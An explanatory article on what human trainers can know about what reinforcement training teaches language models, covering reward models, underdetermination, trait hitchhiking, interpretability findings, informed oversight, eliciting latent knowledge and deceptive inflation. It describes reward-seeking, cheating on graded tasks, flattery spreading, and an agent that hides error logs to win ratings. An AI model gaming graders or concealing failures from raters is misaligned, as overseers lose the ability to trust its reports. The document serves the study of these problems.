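# How much human trainers must understand about what a reinforcement-trained model has learned

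## What trainers see, and what reinforcement training changes inside a model

Reinforcement learning trains a computer system by scoring its behaviour. The system acts, a person or a program returns a number, and a training algorithm adjusts the system so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. Companies that build large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, use the method late in training to make the models more helpful, discourage harmful answers and improve their mathematics and programming. The people who supply the scores see the model's behaviour but not the billions of internal numbers that the algorithm adjusts. How much they must understand about these adjustments for the model to learn what they intended may depend on whether they compare two answers for a few seconds or have to vouch for the finished model.

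### The loop of action, score and adjustment

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) introduces the reinforcement learning loop with the example of a thermostat. The thermostat reads the room temperature, turns a heater on or off, and receives a reward of 1 whenever the room is within two degrees of 70°F and 0 otherwise. At first it switches the heater at random, and the temperature swings wildly. Over many trials, the algorithm strengthens the choices that led to reward, until the thermostat turns the heater on only when the room is cold. The learned rule that turns a temperature into an action is the *policy*. The 1 or 0 is the *reward signal*, and a *trainer* is anyone who supplies or designs the feedback.

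A trainer can understand this learner completely without looking inside it. It has one input and two actions, so a short table of temperatures and responses describes its whole policy. A language model's policy is the rule by which it chooses each next word. Nobody can write a table of that policy, because the possible inputs are all the texts that anyone might type. Feedback is also coarser for a language model. The usual set-up treats a whole response as a single action, so one number may cover several hundred words. Developers also begin with a model that has already learned, from a vast amount of writing, to predict text, so the rewards change an existing policy instead of building one from random switching.

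### Scores from human preferences

Many goals are hard to write down as a formula, even though people can easily recognise them. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) therefore had contractors compare pairs of clips from a simulated robot or an Atari game. The contractors read a task description of one or two sentences, then picked the better clip in each pair. Each clip lasted one to two seconds, and a choice typically took three to five seconds. A separate network, the *reward model*, learned to predict these choices, and the agent was trained on its predictions. People judged less than 1% of what the agent did, yet about an hour of their time was enough to teach a simulated robot a backflip.

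The researchers write that the raters "have no understanding of our algorithm", so a person who knows only the task can teach something fairly complicated. But the designers knew much more. They found that they had to keep collecting comparisons while the policy was learning, because otherwise it exploited weaknesses in the reward model, and they built in an assumption that raters answer at random 10% of the time.

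Developers carried the recipe over to language models. Lambert's reference case is InstructGPT, which OpenAI built in 2022. The company first trained the model to imitate example answers, then trained a reward model on comparisons for about 33,000 prompts, and then optimised the language model against that reward model on 31,000 prompts. The last step includes a penalty for drift. The algorithm maximises

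average reward − β × (distance from the starting model)

where the distance (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how differently the two models spread their probability over possible answers, and β sets how much that difference costs. Developers want the penalty because the reward model only approximates human judgement. A policy under enough pressure will find answers that the reward model overrates.

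To turn comparisons into scores, the standard method assumes that each answer has a hidden strength, r, and that the chance of a rater preferring answer A to answer B depends only on the gap:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

This is the Bradley–Terry model, which is related to the Elo ratings used to rank chess players. The formula gives 50% when there is no gap, 1 / (1 + 0.37), or about 73%, for a gap of 1, and about 88% for a gap of 2. Only the gap matters, so scores of 5 and 4 give the same probability as scores of 105 and 104.

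Nothing in the 73% records a reason. Some raters may have chosen A because it was correct, others because it was polite or because it was longer, and the reward model receives the same evidence in each case. *From Approximation to Emergence*, a 2026 treatment of deep learning theory, puts the point generally: *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the reward as standing for whatever aspects of a response the annotator happened to use, on the examples the developers happened to sample. If the correct answers in that sample were also the longer ones, a reward model that tracks length fits the data as well as one that tracks correctness. (Proofs that rewards leave a learner's goal underdetermined are a stricter version of this worry.)

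### Scores from checked answers

For mathematics and programming, developers often score answers with a program instead of a reward model. Lambert gives the example of adding up all the prime numbers below 20. The model writes out its working, and a program extracts the final answer, compares it with 77 and returns 1 for a match. For code, the program runs the model's function against cases with known outputs. The algorithm samples several answers to each question, shifts the model towards the correct ones, and returns to the same questions many times, sometimes hundreds.

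A checking program is harder to exploit than a reward model, which is one reason many developers of reasoning models have dropped the drift penalty. But it gives no more information about how a response reached its answer. A response that reaches 77 through a lucky mistake gets the same reward as one that adds correctly.

The team running such a process mostly watches a dashboard of metrics. In *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, a practitioner's account of small-scale training runs, Verma (2026) works from the reward, the length of the outputs, their entropy (roughly, how varied the model's choices still are) and scores on separate tests. These metrics can diverge badly. In one of Verma's cases the reward climbed for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell, so anyone watching the reward alone would have thought the run was going well.

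The reward is also only one of the things that determine what a model learns. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) varied the starting model, the prompts and the reward separately in a small artificial task. Rare rewards could not take the model beyond what it could already produce, but frequent, accurate rewards could teach behaviour that the starting model had almost no chance of showing. The effect of "spurious" rewards, which do not track correctness, depended entirely on the prompts. A designer who understands only the reward is therefore poorly placed to predict what it will teach.

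### Reading the inside of a model

A language model's *parameters* are the numbers that training adjusts, and they stay fixed once training ends. Its *activations* are the internal values it computes afresh for each input. An *internal representation* is a pattern of activations that stands for some piece of information, such as the fact that a passage is in French. *Interpretability* is the attempt to find out what these patterns stand for and how they produce behaviour.

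Examining a network one artificial neuron at a time works badly. *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, a survey of the field by Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), explains that networks represent more concepts than they have neurons, so a single neuron may respond to several unrelated things. A concept tends to correspond to a *direction*, which is a particular weighted combination of many neurons. Three tools for working with directions recur in the research.

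A *probe* is a small classifier, often a plain logistic regression, that researchers train to read one property from the model's internal activity. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but not that the model uses it.

A *sparse autoencoder* is a second network that describes a model's activity as a mixture of a few *features* from a very large dictionary. Each feature is a direction that ideally matches a concept people recognise, and researchers do not have to decide in advance which concepts to look for. However, *Why Linear Interpretability Works* (2026) cites evaluations in which sparse autoencoders did not consistently beat simple probes at detecting known properties.

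*Steering* means adding a direction to a model's activity, or strengthening one, while the model runs, and observing how the output changes. *Neural Representations as New Modes of Interactivity* (2026) describes researchers using directions to measure traits such as sycophancy and to push a model towards a desired behaviour. Because steering changes the model's activity, it can show that a direction affects behaviour, which a probe cannot.

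### What the rewards alter

Reinforcement training seems to leave most of a model's parameters unchanged. Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, compared published models before and after reinforcement training and found that between 68.5% and 96% of the parameters were effectively the same. Training on example answers left only 6% to 15% unchanged. When the researchers repeated two of the reinforcement runs and updated only the parameters that had changed the first time, they got nearly the same models as before.

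Part of this is an artefact of how computers store numbers. According to *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (2026), about 99% of parameters receive some adjustment at every step, but most adjustments are so small that rounding erases them. *The Path Not Taken* (2025) argues that rounding exaggerates the pattern but does not cause the underlying tendency to change some parameters rather than others. Either way, even a small change is hard to find, because the altered parameters are scattered across nearly every layer and 5% of a seven-billion-parameter model is still 350 million numbers.

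Features are easier to interpret. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?*, trained copies of the same starting models on the same mathematics problems, some with rewards and others by imitation. They compared the resulting models using a *crosscoder*, a sparse autoencoder that describes several models with one shared dictionary of features. Most features were present both before and after training. Imitation added many new features and reinforcement added few, so the rewards had mainly strengthened or weakened existing ones.

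The rewards also changed behaviour that nobody had scored. One four-billion-parameter model rose from 20% to 50% on a test of common sense after being rewarded only for mathematics, though a larger model showed no such gain. Shi and colleagues traced improvements of this kind to 50 features in the smaller model and 16 in the larger. On two of the tests, switching these features off made the smaller trained model fail over 40% of the questions it had begun to get right after training. Amplifying them in the untrained models corrected many of their errors.

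These effects probably look bigger than they are. The researchers intervened on questions that the trained model had answered correctly and the untrained one had not, so any disturbance could only lower the trained model's score and raise the untrained model's. Several of the tests offer four options, so a model that switched at random from a wrong answer to another option would be right a third of the time. The smaller model's gains were mostly close to that rate, between 33% and 38%. There is decent evidence that the features matter, but weaker evidence that they are a general mechanism for carrying skills across tasks.

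Shportko, Bhokare and colleagues (2026), in *Localizing RL-Induced Tool Use to a Single Crosscoder Feature*, studied a small model after reinforcement training to call external tools, such as a search function. Amplifying one feature raised the model's rate of correct calls by 65 percentage points, though on only 40 prompts and with a wide margin of error (48 to 82 points). The features most specific to the trained model responded more to the fixed template for writing a call than to the general idea of using a tool. Much of the change may therefore be in formatting, which a trainer who sees only a higher tool-use score could easily mistake for better choice of tools. The researchers say that the effect of reinforcement training on internal representations is not well understood.

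### Four levels of understanding and three kinds of trainer

"Understanding what the model has learned" can mean understanding it at any of four levels. The model that adds up prime numbers can illustrate them.

1. *Knowing the task.* The trainer can tell that 77 is right and 75 is wrong.
2. *Knowing how the learner uses feedback.* The trainer knows, for example, that many algorithms score each attempt against other attempts at the same question, so a question that the model always gets right teaches it almost nothing.
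3. *Knowing what it has learned.* The trainer knows whether the model adds or has memorised the answer, and so can predict what it will do with the primes below 50.
4. *Knowing the internal mechanism.* The trainer knows which representations produce the answer, and how.

The levels do not always build on one another. Shportko and colleagues found a feature that controls tool calls, but knowing this mechanism would not by itself let anyone predict how the model behaves when a tool returns something false.

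Trainers differ in what they see and what they are responsible for. A *rater* sees a prompt, a couple of responses and some instructions. The question for raters is whether knowing the task is enough to give useful judgements, or whether they also need to understand how the model will learn from those judgements.

The *reward designer* writes the instructions or the checking program, and usually picks the prompts and the size of the drift penalty. A designer's mistakes apply to every score in the run. Can the designer predict what the model will learn from the rewards by knowing the task and the algorithm, or only by examining what the model has learned so far during training?

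The *responsible team* has to vouch for the finished model, including in situations that no one scored. This raises the question of whether behavioural tests can ever be enough, or whether someone must examine the model's internal mechanism. In a small project one person may hold all three roles, but it still helps to ask which role a piece of evidence concerns.

### Kinds of evidence

A mathematical proof can show that a certain kind of feedback will never answer a question, no matter how much of it a trainer gives. But the proof applies only to learners that meet its assumptions, and real networks may not. Experiments with human teachers measure what people believe about the learner and whether seeing its internal state improves their teaching. Results from a simple learner may not apply to a language model.

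Researchers who examine the internals of a trained game-playing agent can compare what the trainers intended with what the network computes, in a world small enough to check. Tests on language models involve systems closer to those people use, but the internals of these models are much harder to understand, and good behaviour in a test does not establish what the model would do elsewhere. The most direct evidence on whether understanding helps comes from experiments that run the same training process with and without interpretability, including some that reward a model's internal states as well as its outputs. Laboratories' reports on their own models are the only source of evidence on the largest systems in real training, but they seldom include a comparison run, and the laboratory decides what to publish.

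## Theory: why the same rewards can teach different things

*Underdetermination* means that the same rewards and behaviour fit several different learned goals or rules. A trainer therefore cannot tell what goal a model is pursuing just by watching it behave well, or what rule the rewards taught it just from a complete record of them. Proofs about inferring goals from behaviour go back to around 2000. Research on predicting what rewards will teach is newer, and many of its measurements date from 2026.

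### From behaviour to goal

Inverse reinforcement learning starts with behaviour and works out which rewards would make that behaviour the best choice. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), Ng and Russell characterised the full set of reward functions for which a given policy is optimal. The set always includes some useless members, such as a reward of zero in every situation, which makes all policies equally good. Multiplying every reward by ten also leaves the optimal policies unchanged, so the thermostat that earned 1 point for a comfortable room would have the same best rule if it earned 10.

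Designers can also rearrange rewards in ways that look drastic and still leave the best policy alone. Ng, Harada and Russell proved this in 1999, in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*. The designer attaches a number Φ(s), of any size, to every state s, and replaces the reward R for moving from s to the next state s′ with

R′ = R + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount factor, the fraction of its value that a reward keeps for each step the agent has to wait. This is called reward shaping.

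Suppose a robot starts in room A and gets 10 points for reaching a charger. It can go through room B, which takes two steps, or through rooms C and D, which takes three. The discount factor is 0.9. The designer sets Φ to 2 in room A, 10 in room C and 0 everywhere else.

| Route | Original rewards | Discounted total | Shaped rewards | Discounted total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, charger | 0, 10 | 9 | −2, 10 | 7 |
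| A, C, D, charger | 0, 0, 10 | 8.1 | 7, −10, 10 | 6.1 |

With the shaped rewards, the robot gains 7 points for entering room C and loses 10 when it leaves. Φ subtracts when the robot leaves a room whatever it added when the robot entered. Both routes therefore total exactly 2 points less than before, which is the value of Φ in the room where they begin, and the direct route still earns more. Someone who read the shaped rewards from a log would probably guess, wrongly, from the 7 points that the designer wanted the robot to visit room C.

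The theorem concerns the best policy, which a learner may never reach. A robot that has collected 7 points in room C a few times may keep going there until it learns to connect the later penalty with that choice. Designers use shaping to change the course of learning, usually to speed it up. So two reward functions with the same best policy can still teach different things in a training run of limited length.

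*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) extended the analysis to the kinds of data that trainers collect, including expert demonstrations and comparisons between pieces of behaviour. Several reward functions often fit even an infinite amount of such data equally well, so collecting more of the same will not settle which one is right. Whether the ambiguity matters depends on how the trainer uses the learned reward function. For example, comparisons fix only the gaps between scores, which is enough for ranking answers to the same question. But a reward model that scores two answers 5 and 4 fits the comparisons as well as one that scores them 105 and 104, and if a developer blocks every answer that scores below 50, the first model blocks both answers and the second blocks neither.

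Picking the simplest goal that fits the behaviour fails for agents that make mistakes, as Armstrong and Mindermann showed in 2018 in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. Behaviour comes from a goal together with a way of pursuing it, and an observer sees only the combination. Suppose a model solves easy sums and gets hard ones wrong. It may be trying to give correct answers but lack the ability to find them all. It may instead be trying to give exactly the answers it gives, and always succeeding, or trying to avoid those answers, and always failing. The last two interpretations are absurd, but they are about as short as any account of the model can be, because each consists of a description of the behaviour plus one line. The sensible interpretation has to specify both a goal and how the model falls short of it, so simplicity gives no reason to prefer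 it.

A team that must vouch for a finished model therefore has to assume something about the learner's abilities that behaviour does not show. However, the proof covers only evidence from behaviour, so it leaves open whether examining the inside of a network could provide some of what is missing.

### From reward to learned rule

Reward designers know the reward function because they wrote it. But in a 2022 essay, *Reward is not the optimization target*, Alex Turner argued against assuming that the model has learned to want whatever the function rewards, or to want reward itself. In his account, reward strengthens the computations that led to it, and nothing in this process requires the trained system to represent reward, let alone pursue it.

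The algorithms that developers use on language models make the argument fairly concrete. In simplified form, each scored answer changes the model's parameters by

η × A × ∇ log π(answer | prompt)

where η sets the size of the step, A (the *advantage*) is how much better the answer scored than other attempts at the same question, and the last term is the direction in which the parameters must move to make that answer more likely. The reward enters only through A, as a number that stretches, shrinks or reverses the step. The direction depends on the model as it currently is. Imagine two models that both answer 77 when asked to add up the primes below 20, one by adding and the other from memory. They write the same text and earn the same reward. But the update will tend to strengthen the adding in one and the recall in the other.

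Turner's argument shows that a model trained on reward does not necessarily want reward. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) mentions a well-known example, in which an agent rewarded for collecting a coin learned to run to the right, where the coin always was. The argument does not rule out models that pursue reward. If a model reasons about what the grader is checking and scores higher as a result, training will strengthen that reasoning like any other. The argument also does not apply to a system that plans by searching for the action with the highest predicted reward, because its designers have written reward into its decisions.

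Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, combines these points in its "behavioral selection model". A pattern of thought becomes more likely to the extent that it leads to behaviour that gets the pattern selected. Its final likelihood also depends on how likely it was beforehand, given the learner's starting point and built-in tendencies. A designer who looks only at the rewards leaves out this second factor.

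### How unrewarded traits spread

Rewards can also change traits that nobody meant to score. Suppose half of a model's answers to factual questions are correct and half flatter the user, with flattery more common among the correct answers. An idealised update keeps only the correct answers and scales up their probabilities to sum to one. More than half of the model's answers then flatter the user.

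| Kind of answer | Share before | Relative weight | Share after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct and flattering | 30% | 2 | 60% |
| Correct and plain | 20% | 2 | 40% |
| Wrong and flattering | 20% | 0 | 0% |
| Wrong and plain | 30% | 0 | 0% |

Flattery has risen from 50% to 60%, although the grader checked only correctness. Evolutionary biologists have a general formula for this, the Price equation. When the trait belongs to the answer itself, it reduces to

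change in the trait's frequency = Cov(ω, s)

where s is 1 if an answer has the trait and 0 if not, and ω is the relative weight, meaning the answer's probability after the update divided by its probability before. The covariance is the average of ω × s minus the product of the two averages. Here that is (2 × 0.30) − (1 × 0.50) = 0.10, or ten percentage points.

Had flattery been equally common among correct and wrong answers, the covariance would have been zero and flattery's share would not have changed. Every remaining answer is correct and gets the same reward, so a second update of the same kind would leave flattery at 60% and would not remove the increase. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (2026) derives a general version of this result for populations without mutation, showing that average fitness rises as long as fitness varies and stops rising when only the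 fittest types remain.

Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, derived the equation for reinforcement training and named the phenomenon. They compare it to the work of the Soviet geneticist Dmitry Belyaev, who bred foxes only for tameness and within a few generations also got floppy ears and curled tails. Their full equation has a second term, for traits whose score changes even though the text stays the same. This term is zero for flattery, because an answer is equally flattering whichever version of the model wrote it. The term matters for internal traits, because training may change the direction in which a network represents a concept.

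The researchers began with an artificial policy small enough to calculate exactly, with 512 prompts and 16 possible actions for each. Rewards depended on a hidden quality of the action, and they varied the correlation between that quality and an irrelevant trait. The trait became more common when the correlation was positive and less common when it was negative. When no action had the trait, it could not spread.

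Next they trained a language model with half a billion parameters on multiple-choice arithmetic. Each question came with a hint, such as "Another person suggested D", and the reward depended only on whether the answer was correct. The researchers varied how often the hints were right. After 100 updates, they tested the model on 512 questions with wrong hints and measured how often changing the hint changed the answer to match. Models whose training hints had been right at least half the time followed almost every wrong hint. Models trained with no hints, or with hints that were right 10% or 25% of the time, ended up almost unaffected by the wrong hints.

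This differs slightly from the flattery in the table. With four options, a hint that is right half the time is twice as good as guessing, so following it helped a weak model earn reward. Flattery didn't help earn reward and only happened to occur in the answers that were rewarded. The covariance is positive in both cases, so it cannot distinguish them. A designer needs to know whether a behavior earns reward or only accompanies it, because making the hints unreliable would remove the incentive to follow them, whereas reducing flattery would require a penalty or a change in which answers happen to be flattering.

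The third experiment tracked features inside a two-billion-parameter model. Soubki and colleagues chose 15 of the 32,768 features that a sparse autoencoder had found, based on how they correlated with reward before training, and then rewarded the model for solving arithmetic word problems. They updated only the layers above the one they were measuring, to keep each feature's meaning fixed. Features that had correlated positively with reward generally became more active and those that had correlated negatively became less active, mostly within the first three to five of 20 steps. Uncorrelated features ended up close to where they started, although some changed temporarily. Changes estimated from the equation correlated at 0.98 with changes measured directly.

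That figure is less impressive than it looks, because the Price equation is an identity and has to hold for the model before and after any update, however it was trained. A close fit shows that the researchers could estimate the equation's terms accurately from a limited number of samples. It doesn't show that they could have predicted the changes, since calculating ω requires the updated model, and they describe the equation as accounting, not as a forecast. The more informative result is that a feature's correlation with reward before training usually indicated which way the feature would move.

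Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a more ambitious formal framework, *Trait Selection Decomposition*, for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. Apollo, which tests AI systems for deceptive behaviour, developed it with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood, and the team reports confirming it in experiments across several training pipelines and models. Separating the pressures is useful in practice because they call for different remedies. If flattery spreads because the grader wrongly scores it as quality, the designer should fix the grader, but that would not help in the worked example, where the grader is already perfect.

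One interpretability result hints at what else models tend to learn when they are trained on rewards. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning* (2026) looked for features whose average activity rose with reward over a training run. Most of the features it found responded to formatting, such as paragraph breaks and new lines, or to the boundaries between reasoning steps. One paragraph-break feature had a correlation of 0.93 with reward. This fits with Shportko and colleagues' finding that learned tool use depended partly on a template. But anything that rises steadily during training will correlate with a steadily rising reward, so these correlations are weak evidence that formatting contributed to the higher scores.

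### Forecasts from scored samples

A forecast has to rely on what a designer can measure before training starts. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from an American developer of openly downloadable models, describes one. The team took a few dozen groups of scored answers from the model as it stood before reinforcement training. For each behaviour they measured its prevalence p and its advantage g, which is how many standard deviations higher the answers that showed it scored than other answers to the same prompt. They then predicted the change in the behaviour's log-odds, L = ln(p / (1 − p)), with

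dL/dt ≈ 2k × g × p(1 − p)

where k is a learning constant that they fitted on a single completed run. A positive g means that the behaviour will spread, a negative g that it will shrink, and a g near zero that it will stay where it is.

The factor p(1 − p) equals 0.25 for a behaviour that appears in half of the answers and about 0.01 for one that appears in 1% of them. A misbehaviour with a positive g that starts at 1% therefore grows about 25 times more slowly at first than one with the same g that starts at 50%, and then accelerates as it becomes common. *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics*, a post by the research group Geodesic, discusses similar "rich-get-richer" dynamics. A team that sees a flat curve for the first few hundred steps may conclude that the behaviour is harmless when it has barely started to grow.

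Reflection AI tested a related equation, for the rewards themselves, on 318 training runs. Its predictions of how much each part of the reward would improve had a correlation of 0.79 with the actual gains, compared with 0.46 for a simpler predictor based on the best result among several attempts by the starting model. The behaviour equation also predicted whether particular misbehaviours would grow or shrink under different reward functions, and the team used such predictions to design filters and reward changes meant to curb excessive templates and needless formatting. This is a developer's account of its own model, but it is good evidence that a reward designer can sometimes foresee side effects without looking inside the network. To do so, the designer has to understand how the algorithm uses scores and must already have thought of the behaviour.

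The same report describes a side effect that nobody seems to have anticipated. Some of Reflection AI's training tasks required the model to ask a simulated customer for missing information. After this training, the model began to ask unnecessary follow-up questions in ordinary conversations. Adding two graders that penalised this and related habits reduced the problem. Asking questions was correct in the customer-service tasks, so a covariance measured there would have shown only that it was rewarded. On unscored prompts, the relative weights in the Price equation depend on how the network generalises, which the rewards do not determine.

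### Do varied data and the learner's biases solve the problem?

The obvious response is to vary the training data. If the coin appears all over the level, running to the right no longer reliably earns the reward. If correct answers are as often plain as flattering, correctness and flattery no longer covary. This works well for any property the designer thinks of and can vary.

But situations have many properties. Ten yes-or-no properties give 1,024 possible kinds of situation. Suppose training covers 1,000 of them, and the model must choose between two actions in every situation. Each uncovered situation doubles the number of rules that fit the training data perfectly, so the 24 missing ones leave 2²⁴, or almost 17 million, such rules. Real networks are not equally likely to learn each of these rules, which is the stronger part of the reply. Their biases may rule out nearly all the odd alternatives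 before they receive any reward.

Several results suggest that a language model's biases come largely from its earlier training. *Select and Improve* (2026) found that reinforcement training can teach a model which strategies from its pretraining data to use on which problems. This fits Shi and colleagues' finding that rewards mainly strengthened or weakened existing features. Reflection AI had to add examples of declining to answer before it could usefully reward its model for declining when unsure, because the model almost never did so on its own. *Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety* makes the general point that exploration determines which behaviours and motivations the reward evaluates.

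Enough reward can override a bias. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) trained agents in a small world of obstacles and tools, where the agent had to switch to a new action after its own failures. The agent kept to its existing tendencies unless the number of groups of attempts expected to include a success with the new action was above a threshold, in which case it discovered the action and applied it across different rules. A designer can estimate this number before training, but the study covered only one kind of conflict and one family of algorithms.

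It is also hard to infer a model's biases from its performance, and two models that perform equally well can respond quite differently to the same kind of reward. Reflection AI rewrote the example reasoning used to prepare its model, making it more concise and less formulaic. This did not change the model's initial score for conversation, but the model prepared with the rewritten examples then improved much faster under an identical reinforcement recipe.

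Biases also do not reliably point in the direction that the trainer wants. In one favourable case, OpenAI mixed a small share of training on traits such as truthfulness and fairness into its usual process, and the model improved on 44 of 53 benchmarks, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers show small doses of "beneficial trait" training make AI models*. Training on health conversations alone also improved results outside health. Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* contrasts two less favourable cases, both of which began with bad behaviour on technical tasks. Owain Evans and colleagues trained a model to write insecure code, and it became malicious in almost every context. Anthropic trained a version of its Claude model on flawed tasks that encouraged cheating, and it cheated on graded tasks but behaved normally elsewhere, unless a prompt presented the situation as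 graded.

Researchers have made some progress on predicting such outcomes. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) studied over 100 sequences of training tasks and tested the resulting agents in over 250 unfamiliar environments. They found that salient features of the environment affect how goals carry over. That would give designers a reason to look first at the most conspicuous features of their training tasks, but the features salient to a network may differ from those salient to a person.

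However developers vary the training situations, they can never reward a model for what it does when nothing is scoring it, because giving a reward means giving a score. A model that wants to help and one that wants high scores can behave identically throughout training. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that reward-seeking is only one of a family of motivations that fit training about as well as anything can, though Redwood thinks it far from certain that such motivations will arise. One possible countermeasure is inoculation prompting, in which developers explicitly ask for the unwanted behaviour during training, so that a model with good motivations can also score well by doing it.

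More variety might make this problem worse. *Physics of RL* uses a mathematical toy model to compare reasoning about reward with behaviours that score well without it. Even when reward-seeking starts out rarer, it still dominates by the end of training if the tasks are made sufficiently more diverse. This is probably because a trick for one task earns reward only on that task, while thinking about the grader can earn reward on all of them. The paper offers this explanation as a hypothesis, and a toy model can't show which behaviour would dominate in a real model. Still, the result means we can't assume that more varied data will fix every form of underdetermination.

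### What a trainer can infer from rewards alone

In the flattery example, a rater could choose the correct answer every time and still have no way of noticing the problem, because the pattern appears only when someone tabulates many answers. Knowing more about the subject would not help, and it would be unreasonable to expect raters to correct for a correlation they cannot see.

Reward designers are in a better position. They can use scored samples and knowledge of the algorithm to estimate which behaviours are about to spread, at least for behaviours they have named and on the kinds of prompt they have sampled. They can also identify some lessons the model will not learn from the rewards, because it never produces an example to reward. They have to look at what the model currently does, since the reward function alone determines neither p nor g, but they don't need access to internal representations.

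A record of rewards can rule out some hypotheses about what a model learned. For example, a model that reliably earned points for coins in every part of a level did not simply learn to run to the right. But no record, however long, can distinguish between rules that produce the same behaviour in every scored situation. A team that must vouch for the model therefore also needs tests in new situations, well-founded assumptions about how the learner generalises, or an examination of the model's internal mechanism.

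## Theory: what a judge must know to reward the right behaviour

Flattery can spread even when every score is correct. Scores can also be wrong, and this becomes more likely as models become more capable, because a model may have information about its own answer that the judge lacks. The *judge* is whoever decides how good a piece of behaviour was, usually a rater, whose mistakes the reward designer then builds into a reward model.

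### Informed oversight

Paul Christiano, first author of the 2017 study with robot clips, called this the informed oversight problem and illustrated it with plagiarism. In his example, a trainer rewards a model for making original art, and the model copies an obscure picture from its training data. The judge has never seen that picture and gives the copy a high score, so training makes copying more likely. The judge can't detect the copying from the image alone, and searching every published picture for the source would take far more work than copying it did. Even a judge who knows much more about art than the model could miss it.

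Someone judging a painting sees only the result and, unlike the painter, doesn't know where the ideas came from. *Informed oversight*, a short formal statement of this problem on the forum LessWrong, requires the judge's score to be as good an estimate of an action's value as one made with all the model's information. Letting the judge see the model's thought processes might achieve this, but the judge would then have to understand something about the model's "mental architecture". The post describes a solution that assumes little about that architecture as preferable.

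### The guarded diamond

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) makes the problem more concrete with an AI system that guards a diamond in a building full of sensors and machinery. One part of the system, the predictor, uses some camera footage and a possible sequence of actions to predict what the camera will show next. People rate the predicted footage, and the system searches for actions that lead to footage they would rate highly. Many of these sequences are too complicated for a person to follow. One might stop a thief, while another lets the thief take the diamond and leave a convincing fake. Both produce footage of a diamond on its pedestal, so they get the same rating.

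The predictor worked out what the camera would show after the theft, so it presumably represents both the fake and the diamond's absence somewhere in its computation. If it honestly answered "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?", judges could reject the bad plan without understanding how the theft worked or "anything else about the AI's mental state".

The hard part is training a *reporter*, an added component that answers such questions. Developers could train it on simple cases where people are sure what happened, but two different kinds of reporter would get them all right. A *direct translator* converts the predictor's information into human terms. A *human simulator* reports what a person watching the footage would believe. Their answers match whenever people are right and differ in exactly the cases where judges need help. If people mislabel some training cases, the simulator fits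 the data better than the translator, because it reproduces their mistakes.

Christiano and colleagues test each possible fix by looking for any coherent scenario in which it fails. One possible fix is to have a person operate the machinery, try to fool an observer, and then label what really happened. Suppose the camera has a hundred weaknesses, and the operator exploits one that the observer hasn't thought of. A reporter that copies the observer will get the answer wrong in training. A reporter that simulates an extremely thorough person, who checks all hundred weaknesses, will get it right, but it will still miss an attack that relies on physics no human understands.

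They also consider penalising reporters for how they compute their answers. A direct translator should be able to locate the diamond before the predictor has finished working out the footage, so designers could penalise reporters that rely on the later stages of the computation. This fails if a thief rigs the camera first and steals the diamond only when nobody could notice, because what people will believe is then settled before what happens to the diamond. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results*, from a contest for new proposals, describes the idea of rewarding reporters for being sensitive to what is actually happening. If two worlds look identical on camera but the diamond is safe in only one, a human simulator has to give the same answer in both.

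The judge of the diamond plans needs only one honest answer and doesn't have to understand the network. The designer who trains the reporter may need to know considerably more, because the designer cannot tell from the reporter's behaviour on the training cases whether it is a translator or a simulator.

### A failure behind a clean log

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, analysed a more everyday version of the problem, in which raters see only part of what an agent did. In their example, the agent installs software and the rater reads a log, but the agent can add an instruction to its command that discards error messages.

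Here is a simplified version with made-up numbers. A successful installation is worth 10, a failure with a visible error is worth −5, and a concealed failure is worth −6, because the user finds out later. The installer prints nothing when it succeeds, so a clean log could mean either a success or a concealed failure. A fairly trusting rater puts the chance of concealment at 5% and scores a clean log at

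0.95 × 10 + 0.05 × (−6) = 9.2

A concealed failure therefore gets nearly the full value of a success, which is 15.2 points more than it should get. Suppose the installation works 60% of the time, whatever the agent does with the errors.

| Agent's policy | True average value | Average score from the rater |
|---|---|---|
| Leave errors visible | 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−5) = 4.0 | 0.6 × 9.2 + 0.4 × (−5) = 3.5 |
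| Discard errors | 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−6) = 3.6 | 9.2 |

Training on these scores will teach the agent to discard errors, although this is the worse policy. Making the rater more suspicious doesn't help much. Discarding errors raises the agent's score as long as a clean log scores above −5, which it does until the rater is about 94% sure that a clean log hides a failure. By that point, real successes also score about −5.

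In the version Lang and colleagues analysed, the log does record successes, so a missing entry suggests the agent skipped the step. Hiding errors still earns the best ratings unless the rater's suspicion is above 5/(5 + r), where r is the extra harm from concealment. For r = 1, the threshold is 83%.

They also proved a more general result, for cases where what happened fully determines what the rater sees. If the policy with the best ratings is not truly optimal, and the truly optimal policy does not get the best ratings, then the top-rated policy must have at least one of two faults. It may show *deceptive inflation*, which means that it gets better ratings while making the rater overestimate it more. Or it may show *overjustification*, which means that it does less good overall while making the rater underestimate it less. Their illustration of overjustification is a doctoral student who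 spends the whole of a weekly meeting going through last week's work, leaving no time to discuss what to do next. Neither definition requires any intention to deceive. (Later experiments measured how often training misleads real raters.)

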